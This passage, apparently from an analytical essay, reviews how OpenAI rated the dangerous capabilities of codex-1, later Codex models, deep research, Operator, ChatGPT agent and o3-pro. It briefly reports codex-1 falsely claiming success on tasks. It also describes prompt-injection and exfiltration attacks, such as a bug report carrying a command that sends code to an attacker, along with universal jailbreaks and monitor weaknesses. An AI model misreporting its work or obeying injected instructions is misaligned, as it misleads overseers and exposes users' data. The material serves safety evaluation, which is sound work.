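But OpenAI ran codex-1 at medium reasoning effort, the setting available in Codex at launch, and o3 at high effort. At equal effort, codex-1 would probably have had a larger lead. On OpenAI's internal tasks, which the addendum doesn't mention, it was already five points ahead. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches research preview of Codex AI software engineering agent for developers* highlighted this result, reporting that codex-1 outperformed all of OpenAI's latest reasoning models on such tasks. OpenAI could consistently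 advertise a gain of a few points and consider it too small to matter for severe risks, but an addendum that relied on similar coding performance should have included the internal result, where the gap was larger.

Reliability can also be a dangerous capability. When OpenAI later explained why a more advanced coding model fell short of High in cybersecurity, it said the model wasn't consistent enough. An attacker who wants to run many operations without being noticed needs a model that rarely makes mistakes. Training that only makes a model succeed more often at tasks it can already do might therefore still bring it closer to the High threshold.

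The benchmark has also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks, which meant the models had seen those tasks in training. This probably matters less when comparing codex-1 with o3, because the two share most of their training. But on tasks where both models have memorized the answer, equal scores don't show whether one has become more capable.

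The larger problem is that SWE-bench tests software repair. This is most directly relevant to AI self-improvement, and even there OpenAI had put more weight on open-ended research. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI also had to assume that a model whose coding ability has barely changed has barely changed in other areas.

That assumption is plausible for biology, since there is no obvious reason why practice at fixing software would help a model troubleshoot a virology experiment. It is less plausible for cybersecurity. To break into a system, a model has to read unfamiliar code, run commands, notice what failed and try something else, and codex-1 had practised all of these. The SAG's finding is credible in this category mostly because o3 was far below the High threshold. codex-1 would have needed a large jump to reach it, and nothing in its coding scores suggests one.

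### The case for a short addendum

OpenAI could reply that this asks too much of a comparison meant only to look for warning signs. Footnote 6 of the Framework ordinarily exempts a model like codex-1 from additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capability has jumped. OpenAI checked a benchmark close to what it had trained the model to do and found a small change, so it had no such reason. If the model had barely improved at software repair, a large improvement at something further from its training would have been surprising.

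This is a good defence of releasing codex-1 but a weaker one of publishing so little, because OpenAI had built automated hacking tests for o3 only weeks earlier and could have run them on codex-1 with modest effort.

OpenAI also deserves some credit for asking the SAG for a finding and publishing it, when it could have relied on the footnote alone. The SAG found that codex-1 was below High in all three categories. It makes that kind of finding after reading a Capabilities Report, so OpenAI may well have treated codex-1 as a covered deployment and written such a report. If it did, it had test results that it left out of the addendum. Whether it should have included them depends on whether Codex counted as a "major deployment".

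Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the Codex launch, gave OpenAI credit for publishing the addendum, since it could easily have claimed that a research preview built on a not entirely new model didn't need one. The addendum was short, and he saw no need for it to be long. He would have liked more detail on the SAG's finding but was content overall.

He was more concerned about the false claims of success. He welcomed the rise to 85% but said it was still far from 99%. In his view, a model only learns to pretend if something in its training rewards pretending, so OpenAI should find every part of training that does this instead of adding rewards for honesty on top. He argued that the problem will otherwise keep growing.

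Mowshowitz's relaxed view of the preparedness section seems right for codex-1, because o3 was far from High in cybersecurity and a coding model was unlikely to gain much in biology. The argument is less reliable for coding variants in general, and OpenAI's later releases offer a way to test it.

### Later coding models

OpenAI released at least four more Codex models over the next nine months. It published much more about the later ones, though a document's label doesn't reliably indicate how much information it contains.

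| Model | Document | Published tests of Tracked Categories | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1, May 2025 | Addendum, 8 pages | None | Below High |
| GPT‑5‑Codex, September 2025 | Addendum, 7 pages | Cybersecurity gains described, without scores | Below High |
| GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, November 2025 | Full system card | All three categories | Below High |
| GPT‑5.2‑Codex, December 2025 | Addendum, 21 pages | All three categories, plus outside cybersecurity tests | Below High |
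| GPT‑5.3‑Codex, February 2026 | Full system card | All three categories, plus outside cybersecurity tests | Treated as High |

In the GPT‑5‑Codex addendum, OpenAI again wrote that the additional training data emphasised human-like coding style. A few lines later it reported "significant improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks. The SAG still placed the model below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI carried over GPT‑5's High rating in biology and kept the same safeguards. It didn't discuss AI self-improvement in the addendum.

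It's not entirely clear what the improvement was relative to. If OpenAI meant relative to GPT‑5, then training it described as mostly about style had been accompanied by a significant gain in hacking. If it meant relative to codex-1, much of the gain could have come from the newer base model. Either way, SWE-bench barely registered the change. GPT‑5‑Codex scored 74.5%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding*, about two points more than codex-1. (The figures aren't exactly comparable, because OpenAI had by then got all 500 tasks running, as it noted in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025).)

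OpenAI repeated most of the behavioural tests on GPT‑5‑Codex. The model refused every malware task in the golden set and, like codex-1, ignored prompt injections 98% of the time. OpenAI wrote that it did better than o3 on all the baseline safety tests, but the figures don't quite support this. On sexual content involving minors, for example, GPT‑5‑Codex scored 0.945, below o3's 0.957.

GPT‑5.2‑Codex allows the cleanest comparison because OpenAI and an outside firm tested both this coding model and GPT‑5.2, the general model it came from. The results below come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the system card for the next Codex model, and ITPro's *OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex is its most advanced agentic coding model yet*.

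| Test | GPT‑5.2‑Codex | GPT‑5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | 8 of 11 scenarios | 7 of 11 scenarios |
| Irregular: attacks on networks | 68% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 80% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

The two models were about equal at coding and scored the same on reproducing code changes by OpenAI staff. The evidence on hacking is mixed. GPT‑5.2‑Codex solved one more of OpenAI's scenarios than the general model, but by a route the designers hadn't intended. In tests by Irregular, a security firm, it did no better than the general model on any group of challenges and much worse on one. OpenAI nevertheless introduced GPT‑5.2‑Codex as having "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities", and it was the best model so far on OpenAI's professional-level capture-the-flag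 challenges. OpenAI attributed this partly to compaction, a technique that lets the model keep working coherently after it has filled its context window (the amount of text it can consider at once).

On this evidence, optimising GPT‑5.2 for coding probably didn't make it much more dangerous in general, which supports OpenAI's earlier inference about codex-1. But the explanation about compaction shows how a coding variant can get better at hacking through an ability that a software-repair score might miss, in this case persisting with a very long task.

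In its announcement of GPT‑5.2‑Codex, OpenAI described a series of jumps in capability that included that model, then repeated its working assumption that each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. This suggests that OpenAI counts coding variants as new models and that the assumption applies to them too.

GPT‑5.3‑Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the thresholds OpenAI had set on all three of its main cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman making a stronger claim, that it was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

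OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) provides the best evidence against using coding performance as a stand-in for hacking ability. GPT-5.3-Codex performed close to GPT-5.2-Codex at reproducing code changes from a large internal repository, but it solved 12 of the 15 simulated network scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario, it had to notice that a server was running modified software, find a copy, work out how it functioned and exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

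The improvement was narrower than those figures suggest. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges, and GPT‑5.3‑Codex scored 90% to GPT‑5.2‑Codex's 87% at exploiting known kinds of flaws in web applications. Irregular found GPT‑5.3‑Codex better at attacking networks, about the same at evasion and slightly worse at finding vulnerabilities. Neither model solved any of the firm's more realistic multi-stage scenarios.

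Coding practice is also not the only possible reason for GPT‑5.3‑Codex's rating. OpenAI described the model as combining the coding performance of GPT‑5.2‑Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT‑5.2. According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI had also trained it specifically to identify software vulnerabilities. The rating therefore doesn't show that codex-1's training could have had a similar effect, though it does show that two models can score similarly on coding tests and still differ enough on hacking tests for OpenAI to rate them differently.

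Because of the rating, OpenAI wrote a Safeguards Report on cybersecurity, monitored accounts for signs of attacks, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company also diverted some suspicious requests to GPT‑5.2, which it considered less capable at hacking. The Framework would not have required any of this if OpenAI had rated GPT‑5.3‑Codex by its similarity to the previous model at coding.

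### Biology and refusals in the coding variants

The later documents are more reassuring about biology. GPT‑5.2‑Codex scored about the same as GPT‑5.2 at troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures. OpenAI found it slightly better than any other model on virology questions and four points worse than GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max on tacit knowledge. GPT‑5.3‑Codex performed similarly. Because o3 had come closest to High in biology, the lack of a consistent gain there in later coding variants helps OpenAI's case for codex-1.

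However, the coding variants differed sharply in how often they refused. On the tacit-knowledge questions, GPT‑5.2 refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT‑5.2‑Codex. These refusals lowered the general model's apparent score. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't hide the model's ability. GPT‑5.2‑Codex also followed OpenAI's policy on cybersecurity requests less reliably than GPT‑5.2, scoring 92% against 97% on examples from real use.

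Not every coding variant refuses less than its base model. GPT‑5‑Codex scored higher than GPT‑5 in seven of eleven categories of prohibited content and lower in four. But a difference as large as the one on tacit knowledge means OpenAI can't assume a variant keeps the base model's refusals, even if OpenAI is right that the capabilities are the same. OpenAI did test codex-1's refusals, including on malware, but published nothing on how codex-1 responded to the biology questions it had put to o3.

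## Variants that can act through a browser, a terminal or the internet

OpenAI made codex-1 mainly by training o3 further. With several other variants, the larger change was giving the model access to resources such as live web pages, a user's email or a command line. Such access can make a model riskier even if its weights have barely changed.

Part of the risk is that the model becomes more useful to someone with bad intentions. A model that can search and read at length can answer questions it couldn't answer from memory, and it can combine facts that are harmless separately. OpenAI's system card for deep research reports that, before the product's release, an outside tester used it to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a record of promoting violence.

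An agent can also do damage when its user means no harm. If a chatbot drafts a bad email, the user can delete the draft, but an agent may already have sent it. Agents read text written by strangers, and any web page might contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction to copy the user's files to an attacker's website. That attack works only if the agent can reach private data and send it out, and a new tool can give it either ability.

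The Preparedness Framework deals with severe harm, so OpenAI uses it to assess how much a tool helps someone make a weapon or break into a network. OpenAI covers risks outside the framework, such as an agent buying the wrong product or leaking a password, in a separate part of each document.

Two of the Framework's four examples of covered deployments concern tools and access: agentic systems that substantially advance the capability frontier, and significant changes in deployment conditions. In both cases, it helps to know which tools the model had when OpenAI tested it. The results should still hold if OpenAI tested a model with a command line and then released it without one, but they may not if users get a tool the model wasn't tested with.

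OpenAI handled three agents from the o3 family in quite different ways:

| Agent | Launch (2025) | Document | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 2 February, for Pro subscribers | Full card, 25 February | New tests in all four categories of the older Framework | Medium in all four |
| o3 Operator | 23 May | Addendum, same day | Biology only, as far as the addendum reports; no scores | Below High in all three, inherited from o3 |
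| ChatGPT agent | 17 July | Full card, same day | New tests in all three Tracked Categories | Treated as High in biology and chemistry; below High in cybersecurity; no gain found in AI self-improvement |

### Deep research and the problem of looking up the answers

OpenAI released deep research to subscribers on Pro, its most expensive individual plan, on 2 February 2025. It published the system card 23 days later, as it widened access. OpenAI wrote that it had finished its safety tests, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before the Pro launch, and that it did more human probing and automated testing between then and the wider release.

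The four categories in the older Framework were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested the launch version and a research version without the final safety training, each with and without browsing. (The card's current online copy differs from the February original in at least one place, since it includes a table of version 2's thresholds, which OpenAI didn't publish until April.)

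Browsing made the results of OpenAI's hacking tests harder to interpret. Many of the challenges came from public competitions, and people post solutions online. A model with a browser can find the hidden string that solves a challenge by reading someone's write-up, which raises its score without showing that it can hack. OpenAI called this contamination. It can be hard to spot, because a model may come across part of a solution without searching for one.

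For cybersecurity, OpenAI dealt with contamination by counting every success, including the contaminated ones, and still no model reached the High threshold. This was a sound way to rule out a High rating, because the contaminated score was an upper estimate of what the model had achieved in those runs. The method would have been much less useful if the inflated score had exceeded the threshold.

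OpenAI also tested deep research against prompt injection. Against the research version, text-only attacks succeeded in roughly 2% to 4% of attempts, and attacks involving images in 5% to 19%. Against the launch version, four of the five text attacks never worked, and the most successful image attack worked about once in 38 tries. OpenAI expected real attacks to be more sophisticated than its tests, so it also stopped deep research from constructing or visiting arbitrary web addresses. Otherwise, an attacker could get the model to write a user's password or access key into an address and leak it by opening the page.

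### o3 Operator and inherited ratings

Operator, launched in January 2025, was an agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It originally ran on a model based on GPT-4o. In May OpenAI replaced that model with one based on o3 but kept the older one in the API.

In the addendum, OpenAI compared the o3 version of Operator with the original on the tests it had used for the original. The o3 version asked for confirmation before 94% of consequential actions, up from 92%, and before every financial transaction in the test. Prompt injections succeeded against it 20% of the time, down from 23%. These are small gains, and one successful injection in five is a lot for an agent that can be logged in to someone's accounts. OpenAI's main defence, which it left unchanged, was a separate monitor that checked the current screen and paused the agent if it detected anything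 suspicious.

Unnecessary refusals fell from 30% to 13%, the clearest improvement. The new model also refused every request in OpenAI's tests of harmful tasks, such as illicit activities and searches for sensitive personal data.

OpenAI covered severe risks in a single paragraph. It reasoned that o3 Operator "inherits" o3's ratings of below High in all three Tracked Categories because it is a variant of o3, whose capabilities the April card had assessed. To support this, OpenAI said that the extra training was minimal and included data on when to confirm, when to refuse and how to comply with its policies, and that the model had no native access to a coding environment or terminal. OpenAI also said it had checked that the model did worse than o3 on its biology tests, and concluded that the model remained below High in that category.

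This was a better check than the one OpenAI published for codex-1, because it covered biology, where o3 had come closest to the threshold. But OpenAI gave no scores and didn't say whether it had tested a version of the model trained not to refuse. OpenAI had given o3 Operator additional training on when to refuse, so a lower biology score could reflect less capability or only more refusals. The addendum also doesn't mention a decision by the Safety Advisory Group, although OpenAI had reported one for codex-1 a week earlier.

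o3 Operator's lack of native terminal access is a good argument that it falls short of High in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's hacking tests, a model gets a Linux computer with common attack tools installed. o3 had fallen well short of High with such tools, so a version that can only view and click on web pages should fall short too. The word "native" leaves a small gap, since some websites let visitors write and run code, and o3 Operator still had o3's coding ability. But working through such a site by screenshot would be slow, and it's hard to see how it would beat a proper terminal.

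The argument is weaker for biology, because o3 Operator added a browser. OpenAI's main biology tests consisted of questions, and a model's score on those is weak evidence of what it could do for someone by filling in forms or operating specialist software. OpenAI didn't report testing this for o3 Operator, but it did two months later for ChatGPT agent.

### ChatGPT agent and the precautionary High rating

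ChatGPT agent combined the long investigations of deep research with Operator's browser. It also had a terminal with limited network access and could connect to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as "a new agentic model in the same family as OpenAI o3". OpenAI said it was treating the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

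The automated test results gave no reason to expect a new rating. The helpful-only version with browsing scored highest of the models tested on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but still below the median scientist's 42%. In April, o3 with browsing had appeared to beat that median by a point, but OpenAI lowered o3's score below it in July after removing more contaminated answers. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. On tacit knowledge, it scored between the 80th-percentile expert and the expert consensus, as the other models did.

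The agent also showed little or no improvement in the other two categories. OpenAI had replaced its hacking challenges with a much harder set, on which models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower, so it retested o3 and o4-mini for comparison. The agent did slightly better than both models on the college-level challenges and slightly worse on the rest. It couldn't complete either simulated network without being given part of the attack code. OpenAI found no improvement on tasks related to AI self-improvement.

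OpenAI focused its hacking comparison on results without browsing so that the models couldn't look up solutions, which makes it a fair comparison of the underlying models. But web access was one of the main features users were getting, and the comparison doesn't measure how much that access would help a hacker who needed to read documentation or find a known flaw. OpenAI reported no estimate of this for the agent, though it had produced an upper estimate for deep research by counting contaminated successes.

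SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, had eight people try the helpful-only agent. They judged it better than o3 on tasks that benefited a lot from finding and analysing many sources, and about as good on tasks that benefited little. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, whereas o3 averaged 1.5. The sample is small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison against o3. However, the agent also failed 15 hard virology questions that SecureBio had picked in the same way, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

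The product seems to have changed partway through the work. On two further sets of questions, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single short step, often of about 15 seconds. Its scores dropped below o3's. The questions were different, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the drop suggests that much of the agent's advantage came from using its tools at length.

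Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found it better than earlier models at locating obscure publications and at handling requests that combined background, experimental design and practical assistance.

Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated it close to a specialist at answering questions but less reliable at operating tools. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. A less experienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, because the model got some details wrong in ways that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. These findings fall somewhat short of the High threshold, which depends on help to novices.

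### Tools, training or caution

OpenAI based its decision on the fact that its earlier models had nearly reached the High threshold and it had measured a further small improvement. It reasoned that a series of such improvements could together carry a model over the threshold, even if each looked minor.

The evidence suggests that tools account for most of the agent's measured gain over o3 in biology, since the agent matched o3 where searching didn't help and did better where it did. But o3 could already browse the web and run Python. The agent could also act through a browser and a terminal, and it used its tools more thoroughly and persistently. Some of that persistence presumably came from training. OpenAI called the agent a new model but published very little about its training beyond the safety training. Separating the effect of the tools from that of the training would require giving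 o3 the agent's tools and running both on the same tasks, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

Neither influence seems large enough to explain the new rating on its own. If OpenAI had judged the agent as it judged o3 in April, it could have written that the agent was still on the cusp. The main difference is that OpenAI acted on the uncertainty in July. In April it had expected its models to cross the threshold soon, and by July it had prepared the safeguards that a High rating requires, which made it much easier to be cautious.

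OpenAI's reasoning about small steps is a problem for letting a variant inherit its parent model's rating. If each variant is compared only with its parent, every comparison can show a minor change even as the changes add up to cross the threshold. In biology, this objection would apply to a variant slightly better than o3, but not to o3 Operator, whose lower scores, assuming they were real, put it further from the threshold.

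### What the High rating required

This time OpenAI had to write a Safeguards Report, and the card includes a public summary. OpenAI assumed that an attacker would need to question the model persistently for weeks or months. It focused on universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work on almost any dangerous request.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help making weapons and to give only general answers on research that could be misused. A fast classifier checks all traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and its final answers, for content about biology. Flagged content goes to a second model, which uses reasoning to assess whether it is dangerous and can block it. OpenAI also scans conversations for abuse and bans offending accounts.

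In OpenAI's tests, the first classifier caught 96% of biology-related content. The second caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. About a third of what it flagged was harmless. The trained model by itself responded safely to 88% of challenging prompts written by biologists, compared with 78% for o4-mini.

Outside testers still got past the defences of early versions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds, and OpenAI patched them all. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. However, it concluded that the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models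 it had tested.

OpenAI also tested how much the agent helped novices with its safeguards in place. People with no background in biology took hour-long quizzes on two known biological threats, with and without the agent. The average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% and 37.8% on the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and found none. This is some reassurance about the safeguards, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect, and an hour is very short if the attacker OpenAI has in mind would persist for months.

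OpenAI published far less than this for o3 Operator, though the difference in measured capability was much smaller than the difference in what OpenAI had to do. So for a model near a threshold, whether OpenAI reuses an earlier model's rating or makes a new one can matter more than how much capability the new model adds.

### Safety behaviour did not carry over evenly

For risks to the agent's own users, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent against both versions of Operator. The results show how poorly one could have predicted the agent's behaviour from an earlier variant:

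| Test | ChatGPT agent | o3 Operator | GPT-4o Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Resisted attempts to extract data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Resisted attempts to make it fetch private data and send it out | 67% | 75% | 58% |
| Asked for confirmation when it should | 91.0% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 98% | 92% |

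The newest agent was the best at ignoring stray instructions but worse than o3 Operator at protecting data, even though it had access to more. The scores come from tests without OpenAI's monitors and other product defences, so real attacks should succeed less often. To limit what a successful attack could do, OpenAI restricted the terminal's network use at launch to downloading images and certain datasets, and turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker couldn't extract its contents.

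### When Codex got internet access

Codex launched without internet access for its agent, but OpenAI lifted that restriction soon afterwards. In the codex-1 addendum of 16 May 2025, OpenAI named four risks specific to the product and listed the lack of internet access as a protection against three of them: harmful tasks, mistakes and prompt injection. Without a connection, the agent could not take part in "interactive hacking", flood a website with requests or damage a remote database. The container had a connection only while it was installing software, before codex-1 took control.

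On 3 June, 18 days later, OpenAI let users give the agent internet access while it worked. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that access remained off by default, that users could choose which domains the agent could reach, and that Enterprise customers would get the option later. In a post quoted in *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025), Sam Altman announced the change, mentioned "complex tradeoffs" and urged people to read about the risks.

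OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of its documentation for developers, warns of prompt injection, stolen code or passwords, malware and licensing problems. In its example, a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the report contains a command that sends the user's latest code change to an attacker's server. Codex runs the command because it looks like a step in reproducing the bug.

Users can limit internet access to approved domains and to the types of request normally used for reading web pages. Willison thought the approach sensible but pointed out that the ready-made list contained 71 domains, any of which might provide a way to get data out. Limiting request types doesn't fully prevent this, because an agent can put stolen data in the address of a page it asks to read. OpenAI had blocked that method in deep research.

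The addendum's PDF carried no revision in February 2026, and in June 2026 OpenAI still described the product on the addendum's web page as working "with no internet access". OpenAI did add a note about the new internet access option to the launch post, but it refers readers to the changelog and the documentation. A safety document covered the option by 15 September 2025, the date of the addendum for the next model, GPT‑5‑Codex. In it, OpenAI explained that users understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves, and that an agent might need to install software the user had overlooked. OpenAI also acknowledged that network access and web search gave attackers more ways in, but it described its prompt-injection test in the same terms as in May. About 2% of attacks still got through, and the damage they could do depends largely on what the agent can reach afterwards.

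The Framework required OpenAI to assess codex-1 again if the change was significant and meant that the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applied. The change was probably significant, since it removed a protection that OpenAI had relied on for three of its four product risks. It is less clear that the change made either report inapplicable.

OpenAI could argue that a Capabilities Report describes what a model can do, and that an internet connection gave codex-1 new targets but little new skill. o3 had been below High with hacking tools installed, and it could already browse the web in ChatGPT. Anyone who wanted o3 to attack a live system could also have connected it to one through the API. Codex-1 had no Safeguards Report that internet access could make outdated, because the SAG had put the model below High.

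This defence has two weaknesses. With an internet connection, codex-1 could download code and read about vulnerabilities during a task, and OpenAI published no hacking test of codex-1 that combined a terminal with open web access. OpenAI also never published the evidence behind the SAG's finding on codex-1, so outsiders can't tell whether the group gave any weight to the sealed container. If it did, the basis for the finding changed on 3 June.

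The Framework probably didn't require new tests. o3 had been far from High in cybersecurity, and web access alone was unlikely to raise it to that level. If OpenAI had rated codex-1 High in cybersecurity, the sealed container would almost certainly have been part of its Safeguards Report, and OpenAI could not reasonably have connected it to the internet without revising the report.

The Framework doesn't require OpenAI to update a published addendum when it changes a product's protections. Someone who read only the codex-1 addendum after 3 June would have believed that an injected instruction couldn't send their code anywhere, which was no longer true for users who had turned on internet access. A dated note on the addendum's web page, like the one OpenAI put on the launch post, would have corrected this.

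## o3-pro and the claim that the underlying model is the same

OpenAI released o3-pro on 10 June 2025, a week after it let users connect Codex to the internet. It described o3-pro as a version of o3 "designed to think longer" and give more reliable answers. OpenAI had announced further training for codex-1 and a new kind of access for its agents, but it announced neither for o3-pro. It published no addendum, only the sentence referring readers to the o3 card.

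### The launch

In ChatGPT, o3-pro replaced o1-pro. OpenAI offered it first to subscribers on the Team plan and the Pro plan, which cost $200 a month, and planned to give Enterprise and Edu customers access the following week. It could search the web, analyse files, interpret images, run Python and use ChatGPT's memory of the user, but it couldn't generate images. OpenAI recommended it for hard questions that were worth a wait of a few minutes, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 turns pro* (2025) quotes a user whose last four requests had each taken between 19 and 26 minutes.

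Developers could buy o3-pro through the API for $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That was ten times the price of o3, which OpenAI had cut by 80% that morning, as Willison (2025) noted in *o3-pro*. It was still far cheaper than o1-pro, which had cost $150 and $600, according to DeepLearning.AI's *More Reasoning for Harder Problems*. The lower price made this kind of extended reasoning available to people who could not have afforded it before.

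OpenAI gave o3-pro its own name in the API. Under the naming rule that Ted Sanders described the next day, a changed model gets a new name, but OpenAI can also introduce a new name without changing the model. It seems to have used the name o3-pro for a way of running o3.

Near the end of the o3-pro launch entry in its release notes, OpenAI wrote that "full safety details can be found in the o3 system card" because o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3". OpenAI gave no safety results for o3-pro in the entry and didn't mention the Preparedness Framework or the Safety Advisory Group.

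### OpenAI's own comparisons

OpenAI did publish results on how good o3-pro was. It compared the product with o3 at medium effort and with o1-pro on competition mathematics, PhD-level science questions and competitive programming. Johnivan (2025), in *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its ‘Most Intelligent Model’*, gives the figures:

| Test | o3-pro | o3 | o1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024), first try | 93% | 90% | 86% |
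| Mathematics, right four times out of four | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond), first try | 84% | 81% | 79% |
| Science, right four times out of four | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Programming (Codeforces rating), first try | 2748 | 2517 | 1707 |
| Programming, right four times out of four | 2301 | 2011 | 1423 |

OpenAI calls the stricter measure "4/4 reliability". A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all four attempts, so a model that is often right but sometimes wrong on the same question scores poorly.

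On mathematics, o3-pro scored only three points higher than o3 on the first try, but ten points higher when OpenAI required four correct answers out of four. If o3 had had the same 90% chance on every problem, it would have got all four attempts right about 66% of the time. It did so 80% of the time, so its mistakes were concentrated in some of the problems. o3-pro's score fell just three points under the stricter test, so its results on a given problem were nearly always consistent. The extra computing seems to have made o3 more dependable on problems it could already solve some of the time, and to have let it solve a smaller number of new ones.

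The science results fit less well with the idea that the underlying model determines what a product can do. o1-pro is built on a model a generation older than o3 and did slightly worse on the first try, but it scored seven points higher on reliability. On that measure, using more computing per answer made up for the older model.

OpenAI ran o3 at medium effort, which probably makes the gap look larger than it would have at high effort. By contrast, OpenAI had compared codex-1 at medium effort with o3 at high effort.

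OpenAI also asked people to compare answers from o3 and o3-pro. They preferred o3-pro for 64% of queries overall, ranging from 62.7% for programming to 66.7% for personal writing. Sam Altman wrote that he hadn't believed the win rates when he first saw them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called o3-pro "much stronger than o3".

### Outside tests

Independent results were more mixed. Epoch AI's *o3-pro*, a page by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives these scores for the two products:

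| Test | o3-pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's combined capability index | 147 | 147 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 59% | 61% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 5% | 7% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 85% | 81% |
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) | 58% | 52% |
| Fiction.liveBench (understanding long stories) | 97% | 89% |

The puzzle scores suggest that o3-pro's apparent gain over o3 depended on the setting used for o3. In April, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reported that o3 scored 41% on the easier puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium effort. The 61% in Epoch's comparison is well above both, so it probably comes from a higher setting. o3-pro scored six points higher than o3 did at medium effort, but showed no gain over the 61% score.

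Mowshowitz collected other early results. Bindu Reddy reported that o3-pro's overall score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was no better than o3's, mainly because o3-pro did much worse at coding tasks that required it to use tools. Lech Mazur, who runs several benchmarks, found that the score on word puzzles rose from 79.5% to 87.3%, but that the model made things up almost as often as before. The economist Tyler Cowen, by contrast, said that o3-pro hallucinated far less than other models and could solve economics problems that o3 could not.

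None of these general tests measures a Tracked Category, and OpenAI published no scores for o3-pro on the biology, cybersecurity or AI research tests it had run on o3. The science questions are the closest to evidence on biology, but answering exam questions is quite different from helping a novice make a weapon.

On the April questions about laboratory protocols, OpenAI had originally put its helpful-only o3 with browsing one point above the median scientist. Another three points, the gain on the science questions, would have made that lead clearer but left the model well below the scientists' consensus. OpenAI's safety advisers had already judged the model to be close to the threshold, so they would presumably want to see even a modest change like this.

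### How o3-pro produces its answers

OpenAI has disclosed very little about how o3-pro uses its extra computing. On the *o3-pro* page of its API documentation, OpenAI writes that the model "uses more compute to think harder" and that it is available only through the newer Responses API, to support "multi-turn model interactions before responding". This may mean that the model runs several times before the user sees anything. OpenAI doesn't say whether o3-pro writes one very long chain of thought, writes several and selects the best, or does something else.

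OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-thinking-pro as the successor to o3-pro and says that the successor uses parallel test-time compute, which means working through a question along several lines at once. o3-pro may well have done the same, but its successor's design is only weak evidence that it did.

OpenAI's phrase "the same underlying model" is also slightly unclear. The natural reading is that o3-pro uses exactly the same weights as o3, and nothing public contradicts this. But OpenAI had used a similar phrase more loosely that January. The *o3-mini System Card* covers two saved versions of that model and says "the base model is the same", even though OpenAI had trained the later version a little further and the weights therefore differed. When Sanders said in June that "weights are the same", he was talking about the cheaper o3, not o3-pro. OpenAI could have confirmed the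 natural reading by saying the same of o3-pro.

### From the same model to the same card

OpenAI left most of its argument unstated. Presumably it reasoned that o3's weights determine what the model knows and how it responds to dangerous requests, and that its April tests of both therefore applied to o3-pro as well. On that reasoning, a new document would mostly repeat the old one.

This is fairly convincing for refusals. If o3 declines a request almost every time, a system that runs o3 for longer will probably decline it too. (A system that picks the best of several answers might favour a helpful answer over a refusal, so OpenAI would still want to check.)

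For dangerous capabilities, the argument holds only if the extra computing adds little capability or the April tests already allowed for it. OpenAI can't comfortably rely on the first condition while its president describes o3-pro as much stronger than o3.

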